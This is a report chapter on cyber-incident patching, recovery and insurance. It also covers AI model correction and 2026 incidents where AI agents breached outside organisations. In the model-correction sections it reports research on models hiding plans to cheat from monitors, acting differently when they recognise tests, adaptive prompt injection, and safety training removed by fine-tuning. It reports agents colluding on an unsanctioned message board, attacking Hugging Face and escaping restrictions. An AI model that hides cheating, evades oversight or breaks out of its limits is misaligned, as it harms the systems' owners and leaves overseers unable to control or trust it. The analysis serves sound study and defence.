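Letting suppliers update machines automatically is the natural remedy for slow patching, but it also lets a faulty update reach many machines at once. CrowdStrike, an American security company, automatically updated its Falcon software, which watches for attacks on customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that, with no attacker involved, crashed what Microsoft estimated were about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

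CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update, a file of instructions for recognising a kind of attack, that referred to 21 inputs when the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, it accessed memory it should not have. In most programs, this error stops only the program itself, but Falcon ran inside the core of Windows, so Windows crashed too. Earlier tests had missed the error because they accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so the program never tried to read it.

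CrowdStrike withdrew the file after only 78 minutes, but this helped only the machines that had not yet crashed. Many of the others crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to go from machine to machine and delete the file by hand. If a disk was encrypted, they also had to find its recovery key. After about ten days, CrowdStrike reported that roughly 99% of its Windows installations were running again. Insurers covered only part of the losses.

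The usual safeguard is to update in stages. A supplier sends the change to a small group of machines, waits, and continues only if they keep working. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of Falcon until others had tried the new one, and believed this protected them, but the setting covered only the program, not the instruction files that CrowdStrike sent out several times a day. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing those files in stages and given customers more control over them.

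Staging leaves the last group of machines unprotected the longest, and if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, they may break into some of those machines while the supplier is making sure that the patch is safe. A few hours between stages would have been enough to catch the CrowdStrike error, which was obvious at once, but subtler faults take longer to detect. A sensible compromise is to stage every update, shorten the stages when attackers are active, and make sure beforehand that a machine can return to its previous state without using the network.

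Faster patching therefore replaces many small independent risks with a rarer common one. A thousand firms that patch at different times will have a steady trickle of break-ins. They would avoid most of these by accepting the same automatic update, but a bad update would then stop them all from working at once. Abbasi's proposed solution, "autonomous remediation", would need very well-staged rollouts to avoid making such an outage worse.

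### AI and the search for flaws

Verizon's 2025 figures, including the 31%, are better read as showing how well organisations were coping before the most capable AI tools for finding software flaws arrived. In its press release, Verizon encourages readers to attribute the 31% to such tools by claiming that AI has cut the time attackers need from months to hours. But Verizon also acknowledges there that the data predate the latest models, and Help Net Security attributes the slower patching to the growing number of flaws.

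Verizon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had caught between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Munera's summary, the typical user sought help with about 15 attack techniques, and the typical technique already appeared in 55 known pieces of malware. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. So these attackers were mostly using AI to speed up familiar work. But the sample includes only people who used one company's product and got caught, and the most skilled attackers are probably the least likely to use that product or get caught.

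In August 2026, CISA added a flaw in the Linux operating system to its list after AI agents reportedly exploited it inside an OpenAI environment, according to SC Media's *CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*.

AI can also write patches. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered automated systems that searched large programs for flaws and tried to repair them. The systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and produced patches for 11.

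After a competition produces a working patch, somebody still has to decide whether to accept it, and thousands of organisations have to install it. The first step is already under strain. The Center for Internet Security says AI-generated reports have overwhelmed the people who check them, and names two programmes that closed to new reports, the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and the Internet Bug Bounty, run by the company HackerOne. Writing a plausible report now takes almost no effort, but an expert still has to spend time checking it. If a project receives 100 reports a month, spends two hours on each and finds that five are genuine, it spends 40 hours on checking for each genuine flaw before anyone starts on the fix.

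Tenable worries that AI will find flaws faster than organisations can patch them. This seems right for software already in use, because an attacker can exploit a flaw the day they discover it, while the defender benefits only after the slowest machine has been updated. Developers have the advantage with software they haven't released yet. If their AI finds a flaw first, they can remove it before any customer has a copy, and no one has to install a patch. AI-assisted discovery may therefore make new software safer in the long run, but make old software, which much of the world runs on, more dangerous in the meantime.

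### Correcting an AI model

A programmer can usually trace an ordinary bug to a faulty line of code. A developer can rarely do this with an AI model's faults, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, nearly all of which are used in nearly everything it does. Developers have four main ways to correct a model.

The quickest fixes don't change the model itself. One is to add a filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever looks dangerous. A developer can add one in hours, but it will annoy some legitimate users, such as a toxicologist asking about poisons, and people trying to get past it will reword their requests. The developer can also change the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This takes minutes, but the model may not always follow the new instructions.

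Further training changes the model itself. The developer shows the model examples of better behaviour, or scores its answers, and adjusts the weights to make better answers more likely. The improvement may carry over to situations outside the examples, but so may unwanted changes, and nobody can read the altered weights to see which has happened.

The last option is rollback, a return to an earlier version. OpenAI used it in April 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with bad ideas. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, which probably weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The model had done well in automated tests and in a trial with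 a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

Late on Sunday, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was complete about four days after the release. By comparison, customers of ordinary software suppliers take 43 days to install a patch, counting only the patches they finish installing. OpenAI was faster because it ran every copy of the model itself, so it didn't have to wait for customers to install anything.

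The case was also favourable because flattery is easy to notice and OpenAI still had an earlier version that flattered people less. If the update had made the model slightly worse at spotting errors in medical dosages, it might have stayed in use for months. If the flattery had led a user to quit his job on the Saturday, the rollback on Monday would not have reversed that.

The main difficulty in patching software is usually distribution, which takes firms weeks. Developers can distribute a correction to a hosted AI model almost immediately, but they have difficulty knowing whether it works.

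### Whether the corrections hold

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to consult written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking a restriction. In tests covering 26 kinds of situation that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, so the correction had spread beyond the training examples. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert behaviour. The improvement in real use could therefore be smaller than in the tests.

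Narrow training can also make a model behave worse in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A developer correcting a model would not use such examples deliberately, but might easily include some bad ones by accident. This particular damage seems repairable. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a model's behaviour. But the developer must first notice the damage, and would miss it by testing only the model's code.

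A correction can also hide a fault without fixing it, like a software patch that only disables an alarm. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its plan to cheat in its working notes. When the researchers penalised such notes heavily during training, the plans disappeared from the notes but much of the cheating continued.

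These are laboratory results on models from 2025, and three of the four come partly or wholly from OpenAI, so they can't show how reliable corrections are today. But they suggest that a developer should treat each round of training like a new release, test it far outside the area of the fix, and keep the old version ready to restore.

Prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack, is harder to correct, because no earlier version of a model is free of it. Developers have built many defences, and their published results often look excellent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the original evaluations had reported near-zero attack success rates, but had mainly used fixed collections of known attacks. When the attacker could adapt to the defence, as a real one would, attacks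 succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

After a developer correctly patches an ordinary flaw, the same attack fails however often the attacker repeats it. Even a defence that stopped 99% of attacks on an AI model would not give that protection, because an attacker could keep trying. An attacker can send 200 malicious emails for almost no money. If an AI assistant reads them all and each has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%.

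In December 2025, OpenAI wrote about its Atlas browser that it does not expect anyone to solve prompt injection completely. David C expressed the same view that month. His advice to restrict what a deceived model can do suits an assistant that can read a calendar but can't send money, but it doesn't help a firm that wants an assistant with access to its bank account.

### Weights that nobody can recall

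All four corrections require the developer to control the running copies. It doesn't control copies that other people run from released or stolen weights. It can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but it can't change or delete the files on their computers. A licence may forbid some uses of the old version, and a court may enforce the licence against a company it can locate, but neither affects someone running the model anonymously.

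Old copies of ordinary software survive too, as Abbasi's 9% figure shows. But the owner of an unpatched server is usually the person the flaw endangers, so he has a reason to install the fix, even if he is slow about it. Someone who wants a model to help with a crime benefits from its weakness and will keep the old version on purpose, so the correction will miss the people it was meant to stop, even though careful users will update.

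Safety training does not solve this, because anyone who holds the weights can train the model further. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To*, undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with only ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own training service, where OpenAI could at least watch for such attempts and close the account, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain it without an account. Filters do not solve the problem either, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

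Two things limit the damage. The largest models need expensive hardware, which keeps out casual misusers, although this would be little obstacle to a government or a well-funded criminal group. An old model also becomes less useful to attackers as defences improve. If a leaked model is good at finding a certain type of flaw, software companies can use the same model to find and patch those flaws. But these patches repair the software under attack rather than the model, so they have to go through the slow patch cycle, which leaves many machines unpatched. For some kinds of misuse, such as help with making a biological weapon, there may be no equivalent patch.

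The alternative is to leave the dangerous ability out before release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of several models. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text, and did no worse at unrelated tasks. However, a model could still use the information if somebody supplied it in the prompt. The developer also has to decide before training begins what to leave out, so this method can't correct a danger discovered after release.

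## Containing an incident and restoring what was damaged

After patching, incident responders still have to remove any intruder who is already inside and recover the files he has encrypted. How well they do this largely determines how long a successful attack keeps a firm from operating.

### The order of work

NIST's current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025), replaced a guide from 2012, when incidents were fairly rare and a team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new version treats incident response as part of a firm's everyday management. It leaves out most technical instructions because they change too quickly for a fixed document. The basic order of work is still to prepare, detect, contain, eradicate, restore and learn.

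Suppose a food distributor with two warehouses follows this guidance. Before an incident, it writes down who may disconnect a warehouse from the network at night without calling the chief executive. It keeps an up-to-date list of its machines, software, data and suppliers, because nobody can check a server they have forgotten about. It also makes, protects and tests backups, the only protective measure that Nelson and colleagues give a high priority for incident response. They also recommend written procedures for urgent jobs, such as rebuilding the system that checks passwords.

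One night the distributor's monitoring software flags a supervisor's account for copying files from a server he never uses. The software has to filter events before people see them, because a network produces far more oddities than people could read. An analyst then decides whether this one meets the firm's definition of an incident. If several incidents are open, she ranks them by how important the machines are, how far the attacker has got and how easily the firm could recover. Nelson and colleagues observe that the signs of an attack may be more obvious later, but the damage may also be much greater by then.

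The analyst then contains the intrusion by blocking the account and disconnecting the server, or security software does so automatically. The firm might prefer to watch the intruder to learn what else he has touched, but he could use that time to reach other machines, so the guidance tells staff to consult the legal department before they delay containment. Somebody also has to decide how long the firm can work with the server disconnected. The distributor can probably take orders by phone for two days, but not for two months.

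Staff evict the intruder by deleting his software, closing the accounts he used or created, and fixing the weakness that let him in. They have to search machines that seem unaffected as well as the ones they know are affected. If they search carelessly, the incident can continue unnoticed elsewhere in the network.

Staff first check the backups, because restoring an infected copy lets the intruder back in. They then restore systems in order of need. The distributor restores passwords first, then orders and warehouse stock, and leaves the marketing department for later. The people who use each system confirm that it works, and technicians keep watching it. If the attacker was very skilled and some of their methods remain unknown, the firm may have to replace the hardware.

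Finally, the firm writes a report on what happened and what it will change. Nelson and colleagues advise sharing lessons as soon as someone learns them. If the firm waited until the end of a three-month recovery, the other warehouse would have the same weakness for all that time.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, an incident-response business owned by Google, measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a network before anyone notices. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median rose from 11 days to 14 in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers. Mandiant attributes the overall rise largely to intruders who hide in devices at the edge of the network, which often lack monitoring software.

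In 52% of the cases, the victim found the first evidence itself, up from 43% in 2024. In the rest, it heard from someone else, such as the police, a security company or the attacker. A short dwell time therefore does not always reflect good monitoring. A ransomware gang reveals itself when it demands money, so a firm that receives the demand on day five has a dwell time of five days even if its monitoring never worked.

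The early stages of an attack can also be fast. One criminal group often breaks in and then passes its access to another, which steals or encrypts the data. According to Kutscher, the median time between the first access and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance. He advises firms to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. If an analyst puts off a minor alert, a much more dangerous group may take over in the meantime.

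Early warning of a ransomware attack seems to help, but it is of limited use unless somebody can act on it immediately. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations that had suffered such an attack in the previous year. Attackers encrypted data at 71% of those whose firewall never identified the attack, and at 50% of those whose firewall identified it before the ransomware ran. The difference may overstate the benefit of a warning, because Sophos sells firewalls and firms with useful alerts probably had better defences in other ways too.

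Late detection also makes the steps that follow harder. Kutscher describes a hidden program called BRICKSTORM that stayed on some networks for nearly 400 days, while firms commonly keep their logs for only 90 days. A firm that discovers such an intruder on day 400 has deleted the records of the first 310 days. Without them, it can't find out how the intruder got in or list everything he touched, so it can't be sure it has evicted him.

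### Setting targets for restoration

A firm can state in advance how much damage it could tolerate. The recovery point objective is the amount of recent data it can accept losing, measured in time. The recovery time objective is how long it can manage without a system.

The distributor makes its backups at midnight. If an attacker encrypts its files at six in the evening, the firm loses 18 hours of orders. If it can tolerate losing only one hour, nightly backups are inadequate, however reliable they are. Whether the firm can meet its time objective depends on less obvious details, such as how fast it can copy its data back. Copying 50 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes at least 4.6 days, so a firm with that much data and that connection can't meet a two-day target.

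Suppose a larger firm loses $2 million for each day that its systems are down. With good preparation it can recover in three days instead of ten:

saving = $2 million × (10 − 3) = $14 million.

The cost of the outage falls from $20 million to $6 million, which in Lampson's formula is a reduction in *c*, the cost of recovering. If the firm has a 5% chance of such an outage each year, faster recovery saves it an average of $700,000 a year. To get the same benefit from prevention alone, the firm would have to prevent seven out of ten attacks, lowering the yearly chance to 1.5%. Spare servers and regular rehearsals may well be cheaper than preventing that many attacks.

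A constant daily loss is a simplification. On the first day the firm may be able to sell from stock, but by the tenth its customers may have found another supplier. If the loss starts at $1 million and grows by $250,000 a day, the ten-day outage costs $21.25 million and the three-day outage costs $3.75 million, so faster recovery saves $17.5 million. The saving is smaller if customers only postpone their purchases.

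The two objectives also depend on how soon the intrusion is detected. If an intruder entered 14 days before anyone noticed, every backup from those two weeks could contain his software or his changes. Staff can often avoid losing two weeks of work by reinstalling the programs from clean originals and restoring only the data from the latest backup. That doesn't help if the intruder has been altering the data. If a firm keeps backups for 30 days and discovers an intrusion that began 122 days ago, it has no copy from before the intruder arrived.

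### Backups, ransoms and what a payment buys

Among the organisations in Sophos' survey whose data attackers encrypted, 66% used backups to recover it, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom and got data back. Only 2% recovered nothing. Respondents could give more than one answer, and since at most 98% recovered anything, at least 16% both used backups and paid. That is about a quarter of those that used backups. Some that did both had probably backed up only part of their data, and others may have paid to keep stolen files from being published.

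These figures show how often firms used backups, not how often the backups worked. A manufacturer that restored its accounts but lost its design files would count as having used them. A survey Sophos published in 2024 came closer to measuring whether backups worked. In it, 94% of ransomware victims said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57% of those attempts succeeded, so roughly half of all the victims lost at least some protection. Of the victims with compromised backups, 67% paid the ransom, compared with 36% of the others.

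According to Kutscher, ransomware groups in 2025 systematically targeted backups, along with the systems that manage passwords and virtual machines, leaving victims to choose between paying the ransom and rebuilding. He recommends keeping backups outside the firm's ordinary login system, in storage that nobody can alter. Otherwise an attacker who steals an administrator's password can delete them.

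Recovery is often fairly quick. Sophos reports that 55% of victims recovered within a week and 83% within a month, while 3% needed more than three months. However, these percentages cover all 2,158 victims, including the 944 whose data the attackers failed to encrypt. If all 944 recovered within a week, only about 20% of the organisations with encrypted data did. The true share is presumably higher, but probably well below 55%. Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026) reports separate Sophos findings that enterprises took just under three weeks on average to recover, with the largest taking the longest.

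Estimates of how often victims pay vary even more, mainly because researchers count different victims. The backup company Veeam owns Coveware, which helps victims deal with extortionists. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 19% of Coveware's cases ended in payment in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share on record and down from 36% two years earlier. Sim's *24% of Ransomware Victims End Up Paying Out* reports that the share rose among the consultancy S-RM's cases, from 14% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) cites an estimate of 28% for 2025 from Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments.

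| Source | Victims counted | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos, 2026 survey | Those with encrypted data | 48% |
| Same survey, recalculated | All ransomware victims | about 27% |
| Help Net Security, citing Chainalysis | Ransomware victims in 2025 | 28% |
| Sim, citing S-RM | S-RM's cases in 2025 | 24% |
| Veeam | Coveware's cases, second quarter of 2026 | 19% |

Counting the attacks that failed to encrypt anything removes most of the gap between Sophos's 48% and the other figures. Roughly 20% to 30% of victims pay. It is less certain whether that share is falling, because Coveware and S-RM each see only the victims that hire them.

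Extortion payments change sharply from one quarter to the next. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) gives an average payment of $1.88 million and a median of $150,000 for the second quarter of 2026. A few very large payments account for most of that average. Help Net Security reports that in the third quarter the average fell to just over $1 million while the median rose to $400,000.

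A victim that pays for a key to unlock its files can test the key at once, but one that pays the thief to delete a stolen copy gets only a promise. When police took over the systems of the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found data that the gang had promised paying victims it would delete. Coveware also describes the theft of customer records from Klue, a market-intelligence company, in June 2026. Somebody reportedly paid the thieves to delete the records, but a separate criminal group turned out to have samples of the data and the names of the victims.

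Backups don't help against this kind of extortion, which is becoming more common. Attackers stole data in 76% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter, and only 15% of victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted paid. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns partners at American law firms that several gangs are trying to trick them personally, and forecasts that the campaign will affect most of the country's 100 largest firms. Refusing to pay can also end badly. After the government of Berlin refused a demand for 30 bitcoins, the gang published about 5.8 terabytes of the government's data.

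### Maersk and the surviving copy

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine through the networks of companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but its makers had provided no working way to unlock the files, so paying was useless. One of the companies hit was Maersk, the Danish shipping company, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's container trade. Staff watched screens go black across their building, and trucks queued outside terminals where workers could no longer identify the containers.

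Andy Greenberg describes Maersk's recovery in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018). Technicians soon found backups of almost all the individual servers, between three and seven days old, but they couldn't find a backup of the domain controllers, the machines that store a network's directory of users, their passwords and what each user may open. Without that directory, the restored servers could not have checked who was allowed in.

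Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, which constantly copied changes from one another. If a few broke down, any of the others could take over. This didn't protect the company from malware that could reach all of them, and NotPetya wiped every controller that was connected. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack.

The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, and none of the local staff had a British visa. One of them flew to Nigeria and handed a hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London. With the directory back, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 personal computers and 2,500 applications in about ten days. Its chairman said this would normally have taken six months. Staff worked by hand in the meantime, and the chairman said volume fell by only about 20%. Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million. Other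 victims fought their insurers over NotPetya for years.

The power cut was fairly ordinary luck, because a company with 150 machines in many countries will quite often have one offline. If each machine had an independent 1% chance of being disconnected at the critical moment, the chance that at least one survived was 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it was only 14%. Maersk was unknowingly relying on one of its machines happening to be offline. A single recent copy on a disk in a locked cupboard would almost certainly have survived, and it would have cost next to nothing compared with the loss.

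Maersk had plenty of copies but had not tested whether they would survive the same attack. NotPetya also spread too fast for better detection to have helped much. Restoring systems well mattered more, and Maersk had money, skilled staff and customers who were willing to wait.

### Change Healthcare and its customers

Change Healthcare, part of the American insurer UnitedHealth, passes bills and payments between insurers and health care providers. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year. Pharmacists often use its systems to check whether a patient's insurance covers a drug, and hospitals often use them to bill for operations.

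Criminals got into Change's systems on 12 February 2024 and deployed ransomware on 21 February. Nine days is less than Mandiant's median dwell time, but it was long enough to copy a great deal of data. UnitedHealth disconnected Change's systems to stop the attack from spreading, which seems to have worked, since the rest of the group kept running. But the disconnection itself caused the outage for Change's customers. Pharmacies couldn't confirm coverage, and hospitals and clinics couldn't send bills or receive the money that insurers owed them.

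Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, told senators that the attack had also locked up the older backup systems. Pharmacy services were mostly working again after about two weeks, and payments and medical claims started to return in the second half of March. Some services were not restored until November. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March, 94% reported financial damage and 74% reported effects on patient care.

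Change's customers had no quick substitute. A clinic could sign up with a competitor, but it then had to set up its connections with insurers again while thousands of others were trying to do the same. Suppose a clinic has enough cash to pay its nurses for three weeks but can't bill insurers for five. It could run out of money even though nobody attacked it and every system eventually came back.

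Most such clinics survived because someone lent them money. UnitedHealth advanced about $9 billion to providers, and the government brought forward more than $3 billion of its own payments. This money kept clinics open during a restoration that was too slow for them to wait out on their own. A supplier without a parent as large as UnitedHealth could not have lent that much. The attack cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion in 2024, yet the company remained profitable.

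UnitedHealth also paid a ransom of $22 million. The gang that supplied the ransomware disappeared without paying the partner who had carried out the attack. In April, a second gang demanded payment for the same data. The theft affected about 190 million people.

A manager can test for these weaknesses without waiting for an attack. She can look up how the firm learned of its last ten incidents and how many days each had lasted before the firm found it. She can ask a technician with an ordinary administrator's account to try, under supervision, to delete a test backup. If the deletion succeeds, an attacker with the same access could delete the real backups. She can also ask a competitor of her most important supplier how long it would take to connect a new customer, and compare the answer with how long her firm could manage without that supplier. Nelson and colleagues recommend including important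 suppliers in rehearsals, which would show whether the answer is realistic.

### AI agents in other people's systems

In 2026, AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by operating software, got into several real organisations' systems without permission. Responding to such an incident follows the same order, but two parties have to share the work. The affected organisation can disconnect and restore its own machines, but only the agents' developer can stop them at the source. Each may therefore lack information that the other has.

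From 11 to 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that a swarm of its own agents had likely been responsible, and moved to contain them. The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability.

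OpenAI found the attack nine days after it began, which would be a good result by Mandiant's standards, but the agents had finished in about two. The attack had been over for a week by the time OpenAI acted, so containment could prevent another attack but not limit that one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

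METR thought the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. If so, they had less reason than a spy to leave hidden accounts behind, but responders can't rely on a probable motive when deciding how thoroughly to search. Hugging Face could replace any password or key the agents might have seen. Confirming that no copied file remains anywhere is much harder, because someone would have to account for everything the agents passed to one another.

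Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so the earliest breach may have gone undisclosed for three months or more. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The owners could not restore those systems until they learned they were affected, so prompt notification is part of the repair. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. If it also happened before 30 July, the company's first search missed it and so underestimated how far the problem extended, a danger that Nelson and colleagues warn of.

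The slowest known notification concerns the Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system. An agent gained access on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. The people running the agent may have known for weeks before they told the government. Either way, until September the government had no reason to check which records the agent had opened, replace exposed passwords or warn patients. The dates alone don't show when the access was detected or ended, who detected it, or whether anything needed restoring.

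Both developers stopped some of their work afterwards. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These pauses were large-scale containment, but they were simpler than disconnecting Change Healthcare because a developer can stop a training run, keep the saved weights and continue later without disrupting patients or pharmacies. The developer mostly loses time against competitors, which might make it reluctant to pause for long.

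A pause also gives the developer time to learn from an incident, but OpenAI's first pause did not prevent a recurrence. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Press Trust of India linked this wider pause to the agent's escape, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. Later that month, Reuters passed on a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests.

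OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to declare a recovery finished only when it meets set criteria. The food distributor could use criteria that an outsider can check, such as a clean scan of every machine and a week of normal orders. Equivalent criteria are harder to specify for an agent that has twice left the place where its developer thought it was confined.

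## Insuring the loss

Once its warehouses are working again, the food distributor still has to pay the investigators, absorb several days of lost sales and perhaps settle with customers whose details the intruder copied. Cyber insurance covers part of that cost. This works well when only a few of the insurer's customers have a loss in any one year, but badly when one event hits many of them at once. Insurers deal with that danger mainly by limiting or refusing cover for such events.

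### What a policy pays for

*Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study for financial supervisors, describes two main types of cover. First-party cover pays for the firm's own losses, such as investigators' fees, restoring data, income lost while systems are down, and sometimes a ransom. Third-party cover pays for claims by customers and others, for lawyers to contest them, and for regulators' fines where the law allows firms to insure against them. Munich Re, a German company that insures other insurers, reports that 62% of the claims it was actively managing were first-party. Its *Cyber insurance* (2026) lists the main costs as lost income, liability for privacy violations and incident response.

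Suppose the distributor's policy pays at most $1 million, including no more than $400,000 for lost income. The policy has a $50,000 deductible, and cover for lost income starts only after the first 12 hours. Ransomware then shuts the warehouses for five days, and the distributor loses $120,000 of income a day. It also spends $250,000 on investigators and data recovery and pays its customers $200,000, so its total loss is $1.05 million. After the first 12 hours it has lost $540,000 of income, but the insurer allows only $400,000 of that. The insurer adds the other $450,000, subtracts the deductible and pays $800,000. The distributor bears the remaining $250,000, which it can probably survive.

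Coverage also depends on the cause of the loss. Cyber policies commonly exclude war, physical damage and bodily injury, and often exclude failures of shared infrastructure such as the electricity grid. If a supplier's systems go down and the distributor has to stop work, the distributor's policy may pay only if it names that supplier. If a thief uses a fake email to trick a clerk into sending $300,000, without breaking into the firm's systems, the firm may need a separate crime policy to recover the money.

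### How insurers set the price

An insurer can start from the payout it expects and add a margin:

premium = (*p* × average payout) / (1 − *k*),

where *p* is the yearly chance of a claim and *k* is the share of the premium that the insurer needs for expenses, profit and bad years. If the distributor has a 2% chance of a claim and the average payout is $800,000, the insurer expects to pay $16,000 a year. With *k* at 35%, it charges about $24,600.

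Insurers have trouble estimating *p* because many victims do not disclose attacks and attackers keep changing their methods. Currat and colleagues report that insurers therefore examine each applicant's defences, using questionnaires and external scans for weaknesses. Insurers commonly require multi-factor authentication, monitoring software and sound backups. A firm without these may have to pay more, accept a lower limit or go without cover. For rare events that would hit many customers together, insurers usually rely on simulations from specialist firms. Three firms dominate that business, and their models can produce different results for the same set of policies.

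Competition then moves the premium away from the calculated price. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* estimates that cyber insurance rates fell by about 13% in 2025 and another 5% in 2026. These cuts would lower the distributor's premium to about $20,300. If the insurer still expected to pay $16,000 in claims, the amount left for expenses, profit and bad years would halve, from $8,600 to $4,300. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* warns that sustained underpricing could end in a correction like the one in 2021, with much higher premiums and less cover available. A manager who leaves a weakness open because the firm is insured is relying on being able to renew the policy next year.

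### How much of the loss is insured

Swiss Re expects firms to pay $16.4 billion in cyber premiums in 2026 and estimates that premiums have grown about 5% a year since 2022. Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) forecasts faster growth, to about $28 billion by 2030. To reach that, premiums would have to grow about 13% a year from Munich Re's estimate of nearly $15 billion for 2025.

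Swiss Re estimates that 60% to 70% of large corporations have cyber insurance, compared with 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized firms and 5% to 10% of the very smallest. So the firms least able to absorb a loss are the least likely to be insured. Among large corporations, the more common problem is too little cover. They buy average limits of about $120 million in the United States and $90 million in Europe, but over the past five years about ten losses a year would have exceeded $120 million. Currat and colleagues report an anecdotal estimate that even the largest companies can buy only about $750 million of cover. The attack on Change Healthcare cost UnitedHealth almost four times that amount.

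Currat and colleagues also repeat an industry estimate that insurance covers only about 1% of cyber losses worldwide. By comparison, Munich Re says insurers covered 48% of losses from natural disasters in 2025. The 1% figure is doubtful because estimates of the total loss range from $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year. Cyentia's incident counts and average loss imply a much lower total, about $168 billion. But even if insurers had paid out all $15.3 billion in premiums they collected in 2024, they would have covered only 9% of that total. So insurance can't be the main reason economies carry on after breaches. Victims bear most of the losses themselves or pass them on to others.

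### Whether insurance makes firms careless

A firm that expects an insurer to pay for its losses has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a firm has a 2% yearly chance of a $5 million loss and could halve that chance with a security measure costing $40,000 a year. The measure would reduce its expected loss by $50,000 a year, so an uninsured firm should buy it. A firm insured for everything above a $250,000 deductible would save only $2,500 a year. It would buy the measure only if the insurer required it or cut the annual premium by at least $37,500.

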